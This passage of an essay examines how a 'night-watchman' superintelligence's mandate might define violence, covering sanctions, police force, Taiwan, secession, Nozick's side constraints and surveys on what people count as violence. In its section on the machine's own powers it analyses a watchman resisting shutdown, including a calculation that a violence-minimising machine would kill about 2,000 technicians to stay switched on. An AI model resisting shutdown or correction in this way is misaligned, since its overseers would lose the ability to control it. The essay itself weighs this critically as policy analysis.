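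A more workable rule would combine the two lines. The watchman could stop anyone from using or threatening force to keep goods from a population, which covers sieges and blockades, and leave states free to withhold their own goods. The one exception would be that no state could punish a third country for supplying food, medicine or the fuel to keep hospitals running. This rule would still allow arms embargoes, asset freezes and most trade bans, and the watchman would have to check a shipment's contents rather than a minister's intent. It would not help a country whose only supplier refused to sell. For that, the drafters would need something like davidad's guarantee of basic resources, which applies whether or not anyone has attacked.

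The exception would be hard to apply in Cuba because the same diesel can run a hospital generator, an army truck or a tourist hotel, and the Cuban government decides who gets it once a tanker has unloaded. The machine would have to track the fuel to the hospital to keep the exception from becoming a general right to oil.

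## Is policing violence?

Almost every definition of violence covers soldiers surrounding a town and letting nobody out. Police officers who surround a burglar's house do much the same thing on a smaller scale, but few people would want a night watchman to stop them. The *legitimist* definition separates the two cases by defining violence as the illegitimate use of force, so lawful force is not violence.

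### The state's monopoly on force

The definition rests on an idea that the German sociologist Max Weber made famous in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). He argued that a state can be defined only by its distinctive means, physical force, and not by its aims. In his account, a state is a community that successfully claims the "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in its territory. Force isn't the state's normal or only tool, but anyone else, such as a nightclub bouncer, has a right to use it only as far as the state permits. Weber added that kin groups and many other institutions once used force as a matter of course.

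Weber was describing states, not defending them. He used "legitimate" to mean "considered to be legitimate", and he thought people accept a government out of tradition, out of devotion to a leader, or because they believe in its laws. A dictator with devoted followers therefore fits the definition as well as an elected parliament does. An AI could use the definition to identify who runs a country, but not to judge whether a policeman there was right to hit somebody.

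Legitimists go further and call force violence only when it falls outside the state's monopoly. The American philosopher Sidney Hook defined violence as "the illegal employment of methods of physical coercion for personal or group ends", a definition Coady quotes in his encyclopedia entry *Violence*. Coady observes that such definitions mostly attract conservatives, but a radical can adopt the same one, deny that the government is legitimate, and conclude that the police are the violent ones.

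### Wolff's argument that no state is legitimate

Robert Paul Wolff, an American philosopher and anarchist, took this to its limit. Wolff (1969), in *On Violence*, agreed that violence, strictly speaking, is "the illegitimate or unauthorized use of force" to impose decisions on people against their will. On this definition murder is violence, but an execution by a legitimate state is not. Theft is violence, but tax collection by a legitimate state is not. All of this presupposes that some states are legitimate, and Wolff argued that none could be:

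1. Power is the ability to make and enforce decisions. Authority is the right to command and to be obeyed.
2. Everyone has a duty to be autonomous, which means acting only on reasons he can see for himself to be good.
3. Obeying means submitting to someone else's will, whatever the reasons.
4. So nobody can have a duty to obey a state, and no state has authority.
5. Without authority, there is no line between violence and the legitimate use of force.

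The usual reply is that citizens of a democracy make their own laws and so obey only themselves. Wolff answered that this is true only when they all agree, because someone who votes against a law and then obeys it is obeying other people.

Wolff illustrated the conclusion with a policeman who beats a helpless suspect. People call this "excessive force", but if a crowd attacks the policeman, they call it "a resort to violence". The first phrase implies that the policeman had a right to use some force and went too far, while the second implies that the crowd had no right to use any. Wolff thought this distinction was superstition. He still believed force could be right or wrong, depending on the good and harm it does, but he wanted to judge police officers by the same standard as everyone else.

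The last step is weaker than it looks, because a right to use force doesn't depend on a right to be obeyed. A passer-by has no authority over a mugger but has a right to pull him off his victim by force. Police officers could have the same right, and a society could have good reasons to leave most of this work to trained people who answer to a court. Even if Wolff is correct that nobody has a duty to obey the law as such, some arrests would still be legitimate.

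### Coady's objection

Coady rejects the legitimist definition, which says that violence is illegitimate force, because he thinks savage beatings and shootings are violence whoever carries them out. Under that definition, police with proper authority to shoot or beat someone commit no violence. A war between two legitimate states would contain no violence either, since each army has its own government's permission. And where there is no government, as in the brutal state of nature that Hobbes imagined, nobody could be violent, because nothing would be legitimate or illegitimate.

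A legitimist can avoid these results by replacing political legitimacy with moral legitimacy, so that violence means wrongful force. But then killing an attacker in self-defence isn't violence, and violence can never be justified, simply because of what the word means. Coady objects to settling a moral question "by definitional fiat". Finlay similarly notes that "justified violence" becomes an oxymoron on legitimist definitions.

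Coady's example is from Melbourne in December 1994. A man with a semi-automatic weapon killed two strangers in a suburban street and kept firing at police and passing motorists until a police marksman shot him dead. On Coady's narrow definition, the marksman's shot was violence. Coady thinks it was justified, and that the gunman was injured but not wronged.

In *Morality and Political Violence*, Coady complains that people speak of "force" when states do the killing and "violence" when rebels do. This usage makes the state look respectable before anyone has examined what it did, even though states have devastated whole populations and can do more damage than anyone else. "Force" makes him think of officers lifting protesters out of the way, but the subject is usually killing and maiming.

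His objection is even stronger against a treaty than against a philosophy book. Two hostile governments could sign a ban on "violence" if each believed that nothing its own police did could count. They would discover the disagreement only after the machine had started enforcing the ban.

### What stands behind a judge's sentence

An ordinary arrest often involves no struggle, but the legal scholar Robert Cover thought its apparent mildness was misleading. "Legal interpretation takes place in a field of pain and death," he wrote in *Violence and the Word* (1986). A judge explains how she understands a text, and as a result somebody loses his freedom, his children or his life.

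Cover's main example was sentencing. The defendant sits quietly through the hearing and then walks to prison with an escort. Cover argued that most prisoners in the United States walk because they know officers will drag or beat them there if they don't. The judge doesn't touch anybody because her words direct other people to act. Cover refused to "pretend that we talk our prisoners into jail", but he was not calling for an end to prisons, and said that the balance of terror was often "just as I would want it".

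Cover thought that property law also rests on violence, though people see it less often. If a tenant ignores an eviction order, officers will eventually come to enforce it. This is a problem for any mandate that prohibits demands backed by a threat of violence, because on Cover's account a great many court orders are such demands. If an officer's use of force is violence, an AI with this mandate would have to treat the order behind it as a threat.

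The philosopher Koshka Duff, who supports abolishing the police, agrees with Cover about the facts. *Just Police Violence* (Duff, 2024) describes the essential feature of policing as the authorised use and threat of violence to control a population. Duff accepts that calling the police violent doesn't by itself condemn them, because people defend some violence as just or necessary. But Duff thinks that treating abuse as the work of a few "bad apples" hides how routine the violence is, and that people wrongly imagine legal safeguards enforce themselves.

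### Three rules for the machine

Someone drafting a mandate could exempt all lawful force by a state, count all of it as violence, or count only the unjustified part.

| Rule | An ordinary arrest | A lethal police shooting | A government massacres its citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt lawful state force | Allowed | Allowed if local law permits it | Allowed if the government has legalised it |
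| Count all state force | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Count only unjustified force | Depends on the reason for the arrest | Depends on whether the officer had to shoot | Stopped |

The exemption works well for arrests, and most governments would easily accept it. It fails in the last column because a government that wants to kill its citizens can also change the law. Wolff mentions the wartime attempt on Hitler's life, which counts as violence if violence means force that the accepted authorities forbid. A watchman following this rule would have protected Hitler from the plotters and would not have stopped his police.

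Drafters could exempt only force that is lawful under both domestic and international law. This would keep genocide out of the exemption, but the machine would have to interpret treaties that governments read differently. They would also have to limit the exemption to a state's own territory. Otherwise a parliament could legalise an invasion by voting for it, and the machine would fail at its most important job.

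Counting all state force as violence would protect citizens from their governments but would also end most law enforcement. Suppose a thief walks into an unlocked house and picks up the television. The machine does nothing because he hasn't hurt anybody, but it steps in to protect him when an officer grabs his arm. It would also protect tax evaders and fraudsters from arrest. The machine might prevent murders without the police, but obeying laws against nonviolent crimes would become voluntary.

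Intervening only above a minimum scale of violence would remove much of this difficulty. Neyman's watchman leaves one-off murders to nation-states. It could also leave arrests and single shootings to them, but stop any mass killing regardless of who ordered it. It would then not have to judge which governments are legitimate. But a government could kill a thousand critics in a thousand separate raids, each below the threshold. The watchman would need a rule for counting those raids together, as it would for the attacker who blacks out one city at a time.

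Most people probably believe something like the third rule, that police violence is acceptable when there is a good reason for it. In some cases the machine could apply this rule without judging the government. If the man from the fence quarrel has just stabbed his neighbour, officers may hold him whether they work for a democracy or a dictator. But many arrests are for offences that exist only because a government created them. Whether police may arrest a man for refusing to pay a tax depends on whether the tax is fair and whether the people who imposed it had any right to. The machine would have to judge blasphemy laws, drug laws and conscription, and then the governments that imposed them, which few governments would accept.

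### How many people do police kill?

Shootings by police in the United States give some idea of how much force the first rule would exempt. Campaign Zero, which campaigns against police violence, says the federal government doesn't require law enforcement agencies to report when they use force. Private organisations therefore collect the cases, and their results differ. The first two rows of the table come from rival projects that both use the name Mapping Police Violence.

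| Who counts | What they count | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign Zero | All deaths caused by police | 1,365, later 1,382 | 1,314 |
| Police Data Archive | All killings by police | 1,271 | 1,201 |
| *Washington Post* | Shootings only | 1,175 | Not given |

The 2025 figure in the first row comes from Campaign Zero's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026), which reports a 5% decrease, the first in six years. That percentage fits the revised 2024 total in Fox News' *Critics warned Trump’s deportations would spark bloodshed*, but the decrease would be less than 4% from the total that Campaign Zero first published. Police Data Archive's *2025 Police Violence Report* relies on press reports, obituaries and public records, and Davis Vanguard's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026) gives the archive's totals for both years. The newspaper's figure, which appears in Creators' *Police Officer Involved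 Killings Show Modest Decline*, is lower partly because it leaves out people who died after officers used Tasers, physical force or vehicles. Both larger counts include such deaths, so the omission can't explain the gap of 113 between them in 2025.

Campaign Zero's new numbers also leave out deaths during immigration enforcement, according to Kiowa County Press' *Fatal police violence may have declined for the first time in years*, although fatal shootings in Minneapolis made such operations a national controversy in January 2026. The decrease may have been brief. The Economist's *American police killings are rising, even as murder rates fall*, published in June 2026, reported that killings had been rising quickly again since January and that police now account for one in ten killings of Americans.

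Prison Policy Initiative's *Not just “a few bad apples”* (2020) found that other rich countries have far fewer such deaths. Police in England and Wales fatally shot two people in 2024–25, according to Security.org's *Police Violence* (2026). At that rate, American police would fatally shoot about 11 people a year instead of well over a thousand. American officers do meet far more people with guns, and The Economist notes that most of the people they shoot are armed. Where a government controls the press, outsiders can't use news reports to count these deaths, so they may know least about the most violent police forces.

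If an AI exempted lawful force, it would ignore nearly all deaths from police force in the United States. Prosecutors charge officers in fewer than 3% of cases each year, according to Police Data Archive. KGOU's *Oklahoma ranks third in fatal police encounters* (2026) explains that the legal test is only whether the force was reasonable at that moment. In one Oklahoma case, a suicidal 74-year-old former sheriff's lieutenant turned his gun towards two officers, and both fired. It is hard to fault them for what they did at that moment. Someone judging the whole encounter would also ask whether armed officers should have been there.

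A machine that counted only unjustified force would have to choose between these tests, and the choice could affect many cases, since most police killings in 2025 began with a suspected non-violent offence or no reported crime. It would also have to establish the facts. In a small Mississippi town, officers fired at an alleged shoplifter's car and killed a one-year-old inside. The officers say they were standing in front of the car and the driver was trying to run them over. Local witnesses say the officers were chasing it. A superintelligence with a good camera could presumably determine which account is true, but it would still have to decide how much danger justifies shooting into a car.

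### Beijing sends police officers to Taiwan

In the discussion of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the commenter who thought no simple rules could capture international politics offered two hard cases. In one, the Chinese government sends police officers to Taiwan to arrest people.

Suppose 200 Chinese police officers land in Taiwan, without tanks or missiles, with a warrant for its president, whom Beijing accuses of separatism. Beijing calls this an arrest because it considers Taiwan part of China, while Taipei calls it a kidnapping. A machine that exempts lawful force must determine whose law applies. If it counts all state force as violence, it must stop the Chinese officers and also any Taiwanese police who try to handcuff them. If it counts only unjustified force, it must decide whether Taiwan belongs to China, which many governments have avoided answering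 clearly for decades.

Weber's definition suggests a simpler test based on who actually holds the monopoly of force on the island. Taipei's police patrol the streets and its courts try criminal cases, so only its officers would be exempt. The machine could check this without studying history. But like the proposal to fall back on present property rights, the test favours whoever is in control when the rule takes effect.

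Beijing would probably refuse to sign a treaty containing that rule, so Neyman would reluctantly allow an exception for Taiwan. He compares this bargain to the drafting of the US Constitution, when the states compromised over the slave trade because each preferred a flawed union to no union. The comparison is less comforting than he intends, because the people harmed by that compromise had no vote on it, and the 23 million people of Taiwan might not get a vote on this one either.

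An exception could also leave Taiwan less safe than it is now. China has to worry that the United States would fight to defend the island, but it would no longer have to if the machine ignored a Chinese invasion and stopped American ships from interfering. To avoid this, the exception would have to cover Taiwan's defenders and their allies too, and the treaty would then permit a war between China and the United States, which it was meant to prevent.

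Even an exemption limited to police operations would be easy to abuse. Duff quotes the historian Micol Seigel's remark that police "regularly cross whatever lines we think separate civilian from military spheres". A government could give its soldiers badges and warrants and call an invasion a law enforcement operation. The machine would have to classify them by what they carried and did, whatever their government called them.

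Two of Neyman's other suggestions would not help Taiwan much. He considers having an American watchman and a Chinese one oversee each other, but leaves open what happens if the American machine tries to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese machine tries to block it. He also considers resolving unclear cases through a fair bargain in proportion to each power's strength, where Taiwan would count for much less than China.

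### A genocide, then a secession

The commenter's other case is a state that begins a genocide against a regional ethnic group, which then tries to secede. He asked whether the watchman would intervene, and whether it would let anyone else do so. Under Neyman's proposal, it would intervene, since preventing genocide is one of its central duties. Suppose it disables the soldiers' weapons and the killing stops.

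The case gets harder after the killing stops, when the survivors declare independence and the government sends police to arrest their leaders for treason. If lawful force is exempt, the machine lets the government imprison the leaders of a people it tried to exterminate. If all force counts, the machine blocks the arrests, which makes the region independent in practice, whether or not anyone intended that. Under the third rule, the machine has to decide whether surviving a genocide gives people a right to their own state. Many would say it does, but any government facing a separatist movement would want to know how many deaths are enough to create that right.

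Cover's essay shows how old this problem is. He reads the American Declaration of Independence as a legal argument about Britain's constitution. The men who wrote the Declaration had committed treason under English law and would have faced a horrible execution if they had lost. He mentions the secession of the Confederate states as another such dispute, and says that revolutionary readings of a constitution are usually "staked in blood". In 1776, a machine that exempted force Britain considered lawful would have disarmed George Washington's army and left the British troops alone. In 1861, a machine that applied the same rule under United States law would have disarmed the Confederacy. Many people would welcome the second result and regret the first, but the rule treats both rebellions the same way.

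Outsiders might rescue the minority if the machine would not, though the law of war gives them limited support. According to a review of Coady's book, also titled *Morality and Political Violence*, he accepts only self-defence, including collective self-defence, as a just cause for violence. He extends it to all individuals, not only rulers, so a persecuted group could fight back. But the same position, which entered international law in the twentieth century, ruled out wars to protect national minorities in other countries. A machine that reliably stopped wars would stop foreign rescuers even if the law allowed them to act, and perhaps the minority's own fighters too. If its mandate also exempted the massacre, the minority would have nobody left to help it.

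Drafters could reduce the need to judge governments by writing a rule about particular acts. The machine would leave ordinary policing to whoever controls a territory until the authorities there had killed more than a fixed number of people who posed no immediate danger to anyone. Deaths from separate raids over several years would count toward the total. After a massacre, the machine would keep the government's armed forces out of the region for a set period and leave independence to negotiation. The rule would stop a massacre under any legal system while allowing arrests and leaving most police shootings to the courts.

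The rule also has drawbacks. Some separatists might try to provoke a massacre to get the army expelled, just as a dictator might let children die to get sanctions lifted. The rule also wouldn't protect political prisoners. If a government locked up every critic in the country but kept them alive, the machine would classify their imprisonment as ordinary police work.

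## Does the machine's own force count as violence?

To keep an army out of a region after a massacre, the machine would have to use force or at least threaten it. The proposals all give the machine some coercive powers. If its job is to prevent violence, its makers have to decide whether using those powers counts as violence and, if so, whether the machine may use them anyway.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* lists the most powers for a watchman. Neyman's watchman would warn invaders, destroy their weapons without injuring anyone, and monitor the world closely enough to spot attacks in advance. It would also stop or audit rival superintelligences, which could mean overseeing their whole training, and resist any shutdown outside the agreed procedures. Forethought's watchman would monitor heavy industry, inspect how people use computing power, and hold back any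 space probe that didn't carry a copy of the watchman.

### Which of these powers are violent?

The strict definition and Finlay's double-intent account cover only human agents, so a treaty that used either one would accidentally exempt the machine. The table therefore treats the machine as if it were a person.

| Power | Strict definition | World Health Organization | Finlay's double intent | Violation of rights |
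|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning an invader | No | Perhaps, as threatened force | No | No, unless states have a right to invade |
| Destroying weapons | Yes, if the damage is severe | Perhaps, as deprivation | Yes | No, if invaders lose their right to their weapons |
| Watching industry and computing | No | Only if it causes psychological harm | No | Yes, if people have a right to privacy |
| Stopping a rival superintelligence | Only if it damages something | Perhaps, as deprivation | Yes, if it destroys the work | Yes, if people have a right to build one |
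| Resisting shutdown | Only if it causes severe harm | Only if harm is likely | Depends on the method | Depends on who has a right to switch it off |

Disarmament is still violent even if it spares human bodies. The machine gains nothing from a wrecked tank and would presumably strike in a way the crew couldn't prevent, so disarmament meets both of Finlay's conditions for violence, as Stuxnet did. The warning also meets the first four conditions of Nozick's account of coercion. But under the International Court of Justice's rule, threatening force is lawful if using it would be, so the warning is acceptable if the disarmament is.

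A legitimist would call none of these powers violent, provided the treaty made the machine a lawful authority. Under Galtung's definition, however, the machine commits violence if it halts a rival AI that would have cured tuberculosis, because doing so widens the gap between how people live and how they could have lived.

### Violence as a goal and as a limit

If the drafters accept that destroying weapons is violence, whether the machine may still do it depends on whether it must try to minimise violations of rights or refuse to commit them. Nozick drew this distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

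Nozick imagined a mob killing people and burning houses. An official could calm it by punishing a man the mob blames for a crime, but the official knows the man is innocent. If the official's goal is to minimize the weighted total of rights violations, he should punish the man. Nozick called this view a "utilitarianism of rights". He preferred to treat rights as *side constraints*, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. Under side constraints, the official may do a great deal to stop the mob, but he may not punish the innocent man.

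Nozick acknowledged that it seems odd to refuse to violate one person's rights when that would prevent many other violations. He replied that each person is separate, and "his is the only life he has". I may go to the dentist today to avoid a worse toothache next month, because the person who suffers is also the person who benefits. But a society is not a single person, so the innocent man would suffer so that others could benefit.

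This falls short of a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that a utilitarian needn't think of society as one big person, and can simply hold that it is rational to reduce harm, whoever suffers it. And even if nobody has to sacrifice himself for others, it takes a further argument to show that someone else would wrong him by sacrificing him. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) faults Nozick's chapter for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of people may well be a reason to limit what others can do to them, but that doesn't make the limit absolute.

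### One broken arm against five

Suppose the machine knows that a mob will break five people's arms tonight, and that the mob will go home if the machine breaks the arm of a man who has done nothing. All the injuries are equally bad, and no gentler method would work. (A superintelligence would usually find a gentler method, so it should face such choices less often than an official would.)

Let *m* be the number of people the machine injures and *n* the number of injuries by others that it prevents. Let *w* be the weight its instructions give to an injury it inflicts, compared with one that somebody else inflicts. The machine acts if *w* × *m* is less than *n*.

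| Machine | *w* | Score if it acts | Score if it waits | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimiser | 1 | 1 | 5 | It breaks one arm |
| Constrained | Infinite | Infinite | 5 | It waits, and the mob breaks five arms |
| Exempt by definition | 0 | 0 | 5 | It breaks one arm |

The minimiser and the exempt machine behave alike here, but they would differ if the only way to save the five were to injure six innocent people. The minimiser would not do this, but the exempt machine would, and it would injure a thousand if it had to, because its own force is never counted. It would also have no reason to prefer locking a door to breaking an arm. States can exempt police force from their definition of violence because other laws limit what officers do, but a machine given only the definition would have no such limits.

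The minimiser is more attractive because someone who doesn't yet know whether he will be the innocent man or one of the mob's victims is less likely to end up with a broken arm under it. But it would injure the man for certain to prevent five injuries that are only predicted. It should act whenever the chance that the mob will attack is above 20%, since 20% of five is one. At 25%, it would break an innocent man's arm when no attack was coming three times out of four. People have good reason to fear a protector like that, even if it reduces the total number of injuries.

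The constrained machine has a problem with probability too. Nozick considered, in a footnote, giving one's own violations infinite negative weight, but dismissed this as a gimmicky way of turning a constraint into a goal. It would also be unworkable in practice, because any chance of a violation above zero would count as infinitely bad. Even a warning might give someone a heart attack, so the machine would never act. A usable constraint would have to tolerate small risks, or forbid only injuries that the machine intends or is nearly certain to cause.

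A large finite weight avoids the paralysis. If *w* were 1,000, the machine would injure one innocent person only to prevent more than 1,000 injuries. Nozick hoped largely to avoid the question of whether one may break a constraint to avert "catastrophic moral horror". A watchman's drafters have to answer it, because the main reason to build the machine is to prevent catastrophes such as an engineered plague, where *n* could be in the millions. They would have to choose a finite weight or accept that the machine will let a million people die rather than hurt one bystander.

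Davidad's formula scores the world by its worst-off citizen. If a broken arm is worth −3, the score is −3 whether one citizen has a broken arm or five do, so the machine has no reason to prefer one outcome to the other. It would also give five citizens a −2 each to spare another a −3. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* disagrees with telling an AI to minimise violations. In August 2023 davidad described something closer to a side constraint. The superintelligence would stay in a box, and people would take from it only plans that verifiably respect the natural boundaries of humans.

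### When the injured person is the attacker

Most people's view changes if the man with the broken arm was about to attack the other five. *Self Defense Without Imminence* (2019) sorts explanations of why it is permissible to hurt an attacker into three groups. In the first, his malicious intentions make it permissible. In the second, he forfeits his own right against attack through his aggression, and in the third, he is liable because he created an unjust threat. The three usually lead to the same conclusion, but a sleepwalker with a knife has no malicious intentions, so a machine following the first might have to let him stab someone.

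Nozick held that a ban on aggression doesn't rule out defensive force against someone who is dangerous through no fault of his own. In his example, somebody throws a man down a well at you. The man will survive the landing and you won't, but you have a ray gun that could disintegrate him first. Nozick didn't settle whether you may fire. He also left open what you may do about *innocent shields*, such as prisoners whom an invader straps to the front of his tanks, and whether they may shoot back in self-defence if you may injure them to stop the tank. He admitted that anyone who makes nonaggression central has to answer such questions eventually. A watchman that could disable a tank's engine from a distance might avoid the question about the prisoners, but an invader would look for a shield that the watchman couldn't avoid hurting.

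Allowing defensive force also raises the question of how early the machine may use it. Vallentyne (2022) argues that there can be a right to kill an unjust attacker even when the lethal attack is far in the future and unlikely to happen. This right would seldom matter for a person, because few of us know who might try to kill us in ten years, but a superintelligence might be able to identify many potential attackers. If it applied Vallentyne's view to 1,000 people who each had a 1% chance of killing someone, it could kill all of them to prevent about ten murders. That permission would hardly constrain the machine, so the people drafting its rules would probably want to keep the traditional requirement that an attack be imminent, at least for force that injures.

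The word "aggression" also raises an older difficulty, because one seems to need an account of people's rights before one can identify aggression, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A machine that may use force only against aggressors would need that account too. For example, one commenter on Neyman's proposal asked whether trespassing or squatting on someone's land initiates violence. If it does, an owner who drags the squatter out is defending himself, and if it doesn't, the owner is the attacker.

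### Rivals and the off switch

Stopping a rival superintelligence is harder to defend than stopping an invader, because the rival's builders may not have attacked anyone. Nozick faced the same problem with states. A state claims the sole right to decide who may use force, and it may punish people merely for setting themselves up as an alternative authority. Anarchists objected that even a minimal state therefore violates rights, since it suppresses competitors who protect their customers peacefully, and Nozick spent much of his book trying to answer them.

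Part of his answer was that one may sometimes cross a person's boundary without consent, as long as one compensates them enough to leave them no worse off overall. Neyman would let his watchman earn money in the world economy to pay for its own improvement, so it could presumably pay a factory for a day lost to an inspection, but it could hardly pay a company what a superintelligence would have been worth. And according to the encyclopedia, compensation makes up for a loss but doesn't undo the wrong of using someone.

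Another commenter thought a global monopoly on violence was "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism" and preferred several watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to one that suited them. This would remove much of the need to suppress rivals. But everyone would be only as safe as the laxest watchman made them, because an engineered virus released in one territory can spread to the others.

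The choice between a goal and a limit matters most when the machine resists shutdown. The World Health Organization's estimates for 2000 imply about 2,270 deaths a day from homicide and war. Suppose a minimiser had prevented all such deaths, and some technicians wanted to switch it off for a day without permission. If the killing would return to its old rate, the minimiser should be willing to kill about 2,000 technicians to stay on. The force it may use to protect itself increases with the good it does. A constrained machine could lock the door and call for help, but it couldn't hurt the people breaking the door down. A determined enough crew might therefore manage to switch it off, which many people would consider an advantage.

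### Watching without touching

None of the narrow definitions counts surveillance as violence, so a constraint that only forbids the machine to commit violence would not limit how much it watches. Keeping surveillance "minimally intrusive," as Neyman hopes it will be, requires a separate rule.

Forethought's watchman would have to detect attempts to build superweapons, launch spacecraft or blind the watchman itself. Forethought concedes that the plan may make the future worse for some people because it is incompatible with some conceptions of freedom, self-determination or privacy. It suggests matching the level of surveillance to the danger. Missing a few people who evade galactic taxes would do little harm, but the watchman would have to catch everyone who tries to destroy the universe.

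They also think nobody should trust a present-day government with this power, because tools for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. They support the watchman only if it is guaranteed to enforce nothing beyond the narrow code, and they expect provably secure AI systems to make that guarantee possible eventually.

That condition seems right, but it guarantees only that the machine follows the code, whatever the code contains. Forethought also wants legitimate authorities to be able to update the code, for instance by a universal vote. A later vote could ban blasphemy, and a perfectly reliable machine would then enforce the ban with the surveillance it already had.

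### Three ways to avoid the problem

In a footnote about people who would hate living under a Sysop, Yudkowsky described a man who tries to get a laser and receives an "illegal operation" error. Nobody grabs or punishes him. Yudkowsky meant the example to show that an all-powerful system needn't be intrusive. He also called the picture "incredibly anthropomorphic" and compared it to a child's fantasy.

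If every attack failed like this, the machine would rarely have to injure anyone. But it can block the laser only if it already controls the matter the laser is made of. Yudkowsky imagined the Sysop sweeping the Earth with microscopic machines, which most governments would regard as an invasion. The error message also works better for lasers than for fists. If a man swings at his wife and the machine stops his arm in mid-air, it has taken hold of his body, as a police officer does when he catches someone's wrist.

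Davidad, who suggested that the watchman should perhaps defend even aggressors' boundaries, also wanted it to be able to "credibly threaten force". These ideas are compatible when an aggressor depends on weapons, because the machine can threaten to destroy them, but they conflict when he is strangling someone with his bare hands. The machine would then have to hold his arms or sedate him, which crosses his boundary, and its threat to do so wouldn't be credible if he knew the treaty forbade it. The rule would need an exception for brief, harmless restraint, and someone would have to decide how much restraint is harmless.

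The third suggestion is to make people better at defending themselves. *Plausibility of cyborgism for protecting boundaries?* compares a global police AI to a parent who keeps a child safe by never letting him outdoors. It would be better to help the child grow stronger. The post's methods for defending boundaries "from the inside" include an AI assistant that filters out manipulative messages, personal antibody printers, strong encryption and, if nanotechnology makes it possible, an assistant that shields its owner from physical attack. With enough of these defenses, nobody would need a central machine with a monopoly on force.

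Some items on the list, such as an antibody printer, injure no one and would be worth having under any definition of violence. But the list also includes AI assistants that help police predict and prevent crime, which is policing from the outside again. A shield that fought back would face the same choices as the watchman. Billions of shields would make those choices separately, and two of them might each injure the other's owner in self-defence. Babies and prisoners also can't choose or control their own defences. The worst case is Yudkowsky's polis, whose ruler tortures the inhabitants behind perfect walls. Forethought has the same worry about star systems that nobody can conquer. Better shields protect the torturer too, so this approach works best against attacks from outside and hardly at all against abuse within.

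### Wide definitions and the machine's own conduct

A wide definition of violence adds to what the machine must prevent and to what it may not do. Suppose violence includes any violation of rights, and people have a right to privacy. The machine must then stop every jealous husband and secret service that spies on anybody. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that offenders are spying on 10 million people, and that the machine can find them only by watching all 8 billion people. A minimiser that counted each person it watched as one violation would leave the offenders alone. A constrained machine couldn't watch anyone without consent, so it couldn't find the offenders either, while an exempt machine would watch everybody.

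A ban on torture could have the same effect if it covers software minds. Someone would first have to say exactly what a negatively valenced (roughly, unpleasant) experience is, and a commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* notes that the scenario's supplement on space lists this question. Even with an answer, the machine might have to read a mind to find out whether it was suffering, which would be an extreme intrusion. Galtung's definition creates a similar problem, because ending avoidable hunger might require the machine to take grain by force from people who won't share it.

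Part of the difficulty comes from using the word "violence" to define both what the machine must prevent and what it may not do. Drafters could instead write a short list of things the machine must prevent, such as mass killing, and a longer list of things it may never do, such as injuring bystanders, cutting off a town's food or using what it sees for anything other than prevention. A long list of prohibitions is much safer than a long list of things to prevent, because the machine can obey prohibitions by doing nothing, provided they don't include failing to help. But the prohibitions can't rule out every search, or the machine would be unable to find a virus it is supposed to stop.

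## Do people agree on what violence is, and who could settle disputed cases?

Even a short list of things to prevent contains words that people read differently. If drafters added "serious violence" to cover anything they had forgotten, somebody would have to decide what counts. The easiest solution would be to let the machine use the word as ordinary people do. Justice Gorsuch did something similar when he cited a database of American English to interpret "use of physical force", and a superintelligence could ask everyone on Earth. But this works only if people mostly agree and their answers don't depend much on how they are asked.

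### What surveys measure when they ask about violence

American surveys often ask Democrats and Republicans how far their own party would be justified in using violence to get what it wants politically. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues tested such questions in four experiments with about 4,900 people (*Current research overstates American support for political violence*, 2022). Their median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9%, compared with a median of 18.5% for earlier estimates.

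They blame part of the gap on the word "violence", which each person has to interpret. Suppose some people think of assault and the rest think of murder. Then

measured support = (support for assault × share thinking of assault) + (support for murder × share thinking of murder).

If 20% would support an assault and 2% a murder, and people split evenly between the two readings, the survey reports 11%. If 80% think of assault the following year, it reports 16.4%, although nobody has changed their mind about either crime. (These numbers are invented.)

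Inattentive respondents cause the rest of the gap. The usual question has five possible answers, from "not at all" to "a great deal", and researchers counted the last four as support. Anyone who picks at random has an 80% chance of being counted as a supporter of violence. In the first experiment, 31% of participants couldn't name the state where a news story they had just read took place. If that many people answered at random and nobody else supported violence, the survey would still show 24.8% support.

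Participants read a story about a man who drove his car into political opponents. Among those who had paid enough attention to name the state where it happened, 12% called the attack justified, compared with 38% of those who couldn't name it. Of the attentive group, 93% wanted the driver charged. In another experiment, where the attack was a fatal shooting, 99% wanted the attacker charged. So people who give confusing answers about "violence" agree much more about what should happen to a particular attacker.

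Researchers can't discard everyone who fails such a check, because it misclassifies some people and discarding them changes the sample. *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents* (Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood, 2024) corrected for this and still found less support than earlier studies had. The researchers who devised the older question dispute the criticism and maintain that partisan context affects violent views.

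A machine could ask people what they mean by violence. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) describes a survey by an Ohio State University institute in which an AI interviewer did this. Most people who had said that force or violence could be justified had misunderstood the question. Some, for instance, took "force" to mean legal pressure or soldiers acting as police. However, opinions became more polarised after the interviewer clarified the question, which suggests that the conversation influenced them. A superintelligence that interviewed everybody about violence might partly teach them its own definition.

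### Can words be violence?

In October 2025, a month after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed at a Utah university, the American free speech group FIRE (2025) surveyed 2,028 undergraduates and announced that nine in ten believed "words can be violence". That figure includes students who agreed only slightly. *College students on words and violence* (Paulson, 2025) reports that the statement described the thoughts of 22% of students completely, 25% mostly, 28% somewhat, 15% slightly and 9% not at all.

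Depending on which answers count as agreement, 90%, 75%, 47% or 22% of students agree that words can be violence. A machine that followed the majority would count some words as violence under the first two cut-offs and none under the others. It is also unclear from the answers which words the students had in mind. Ken Paulson, who directs a free speech centre, thinks a threat to murder someone is clearly violent. A student thinking of such threats could have given the same answer as one thinking of insults.

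The survey also included the slogan "silence is violence", which resembles Harris's view that failing to prevent harm can be violent. According to the Washington Examiner's *Violence and 'violence'*, 79% of students agreed with the slogan at least slightly, but only 29% agreed mostly or completely.

### Who did it, and who started it

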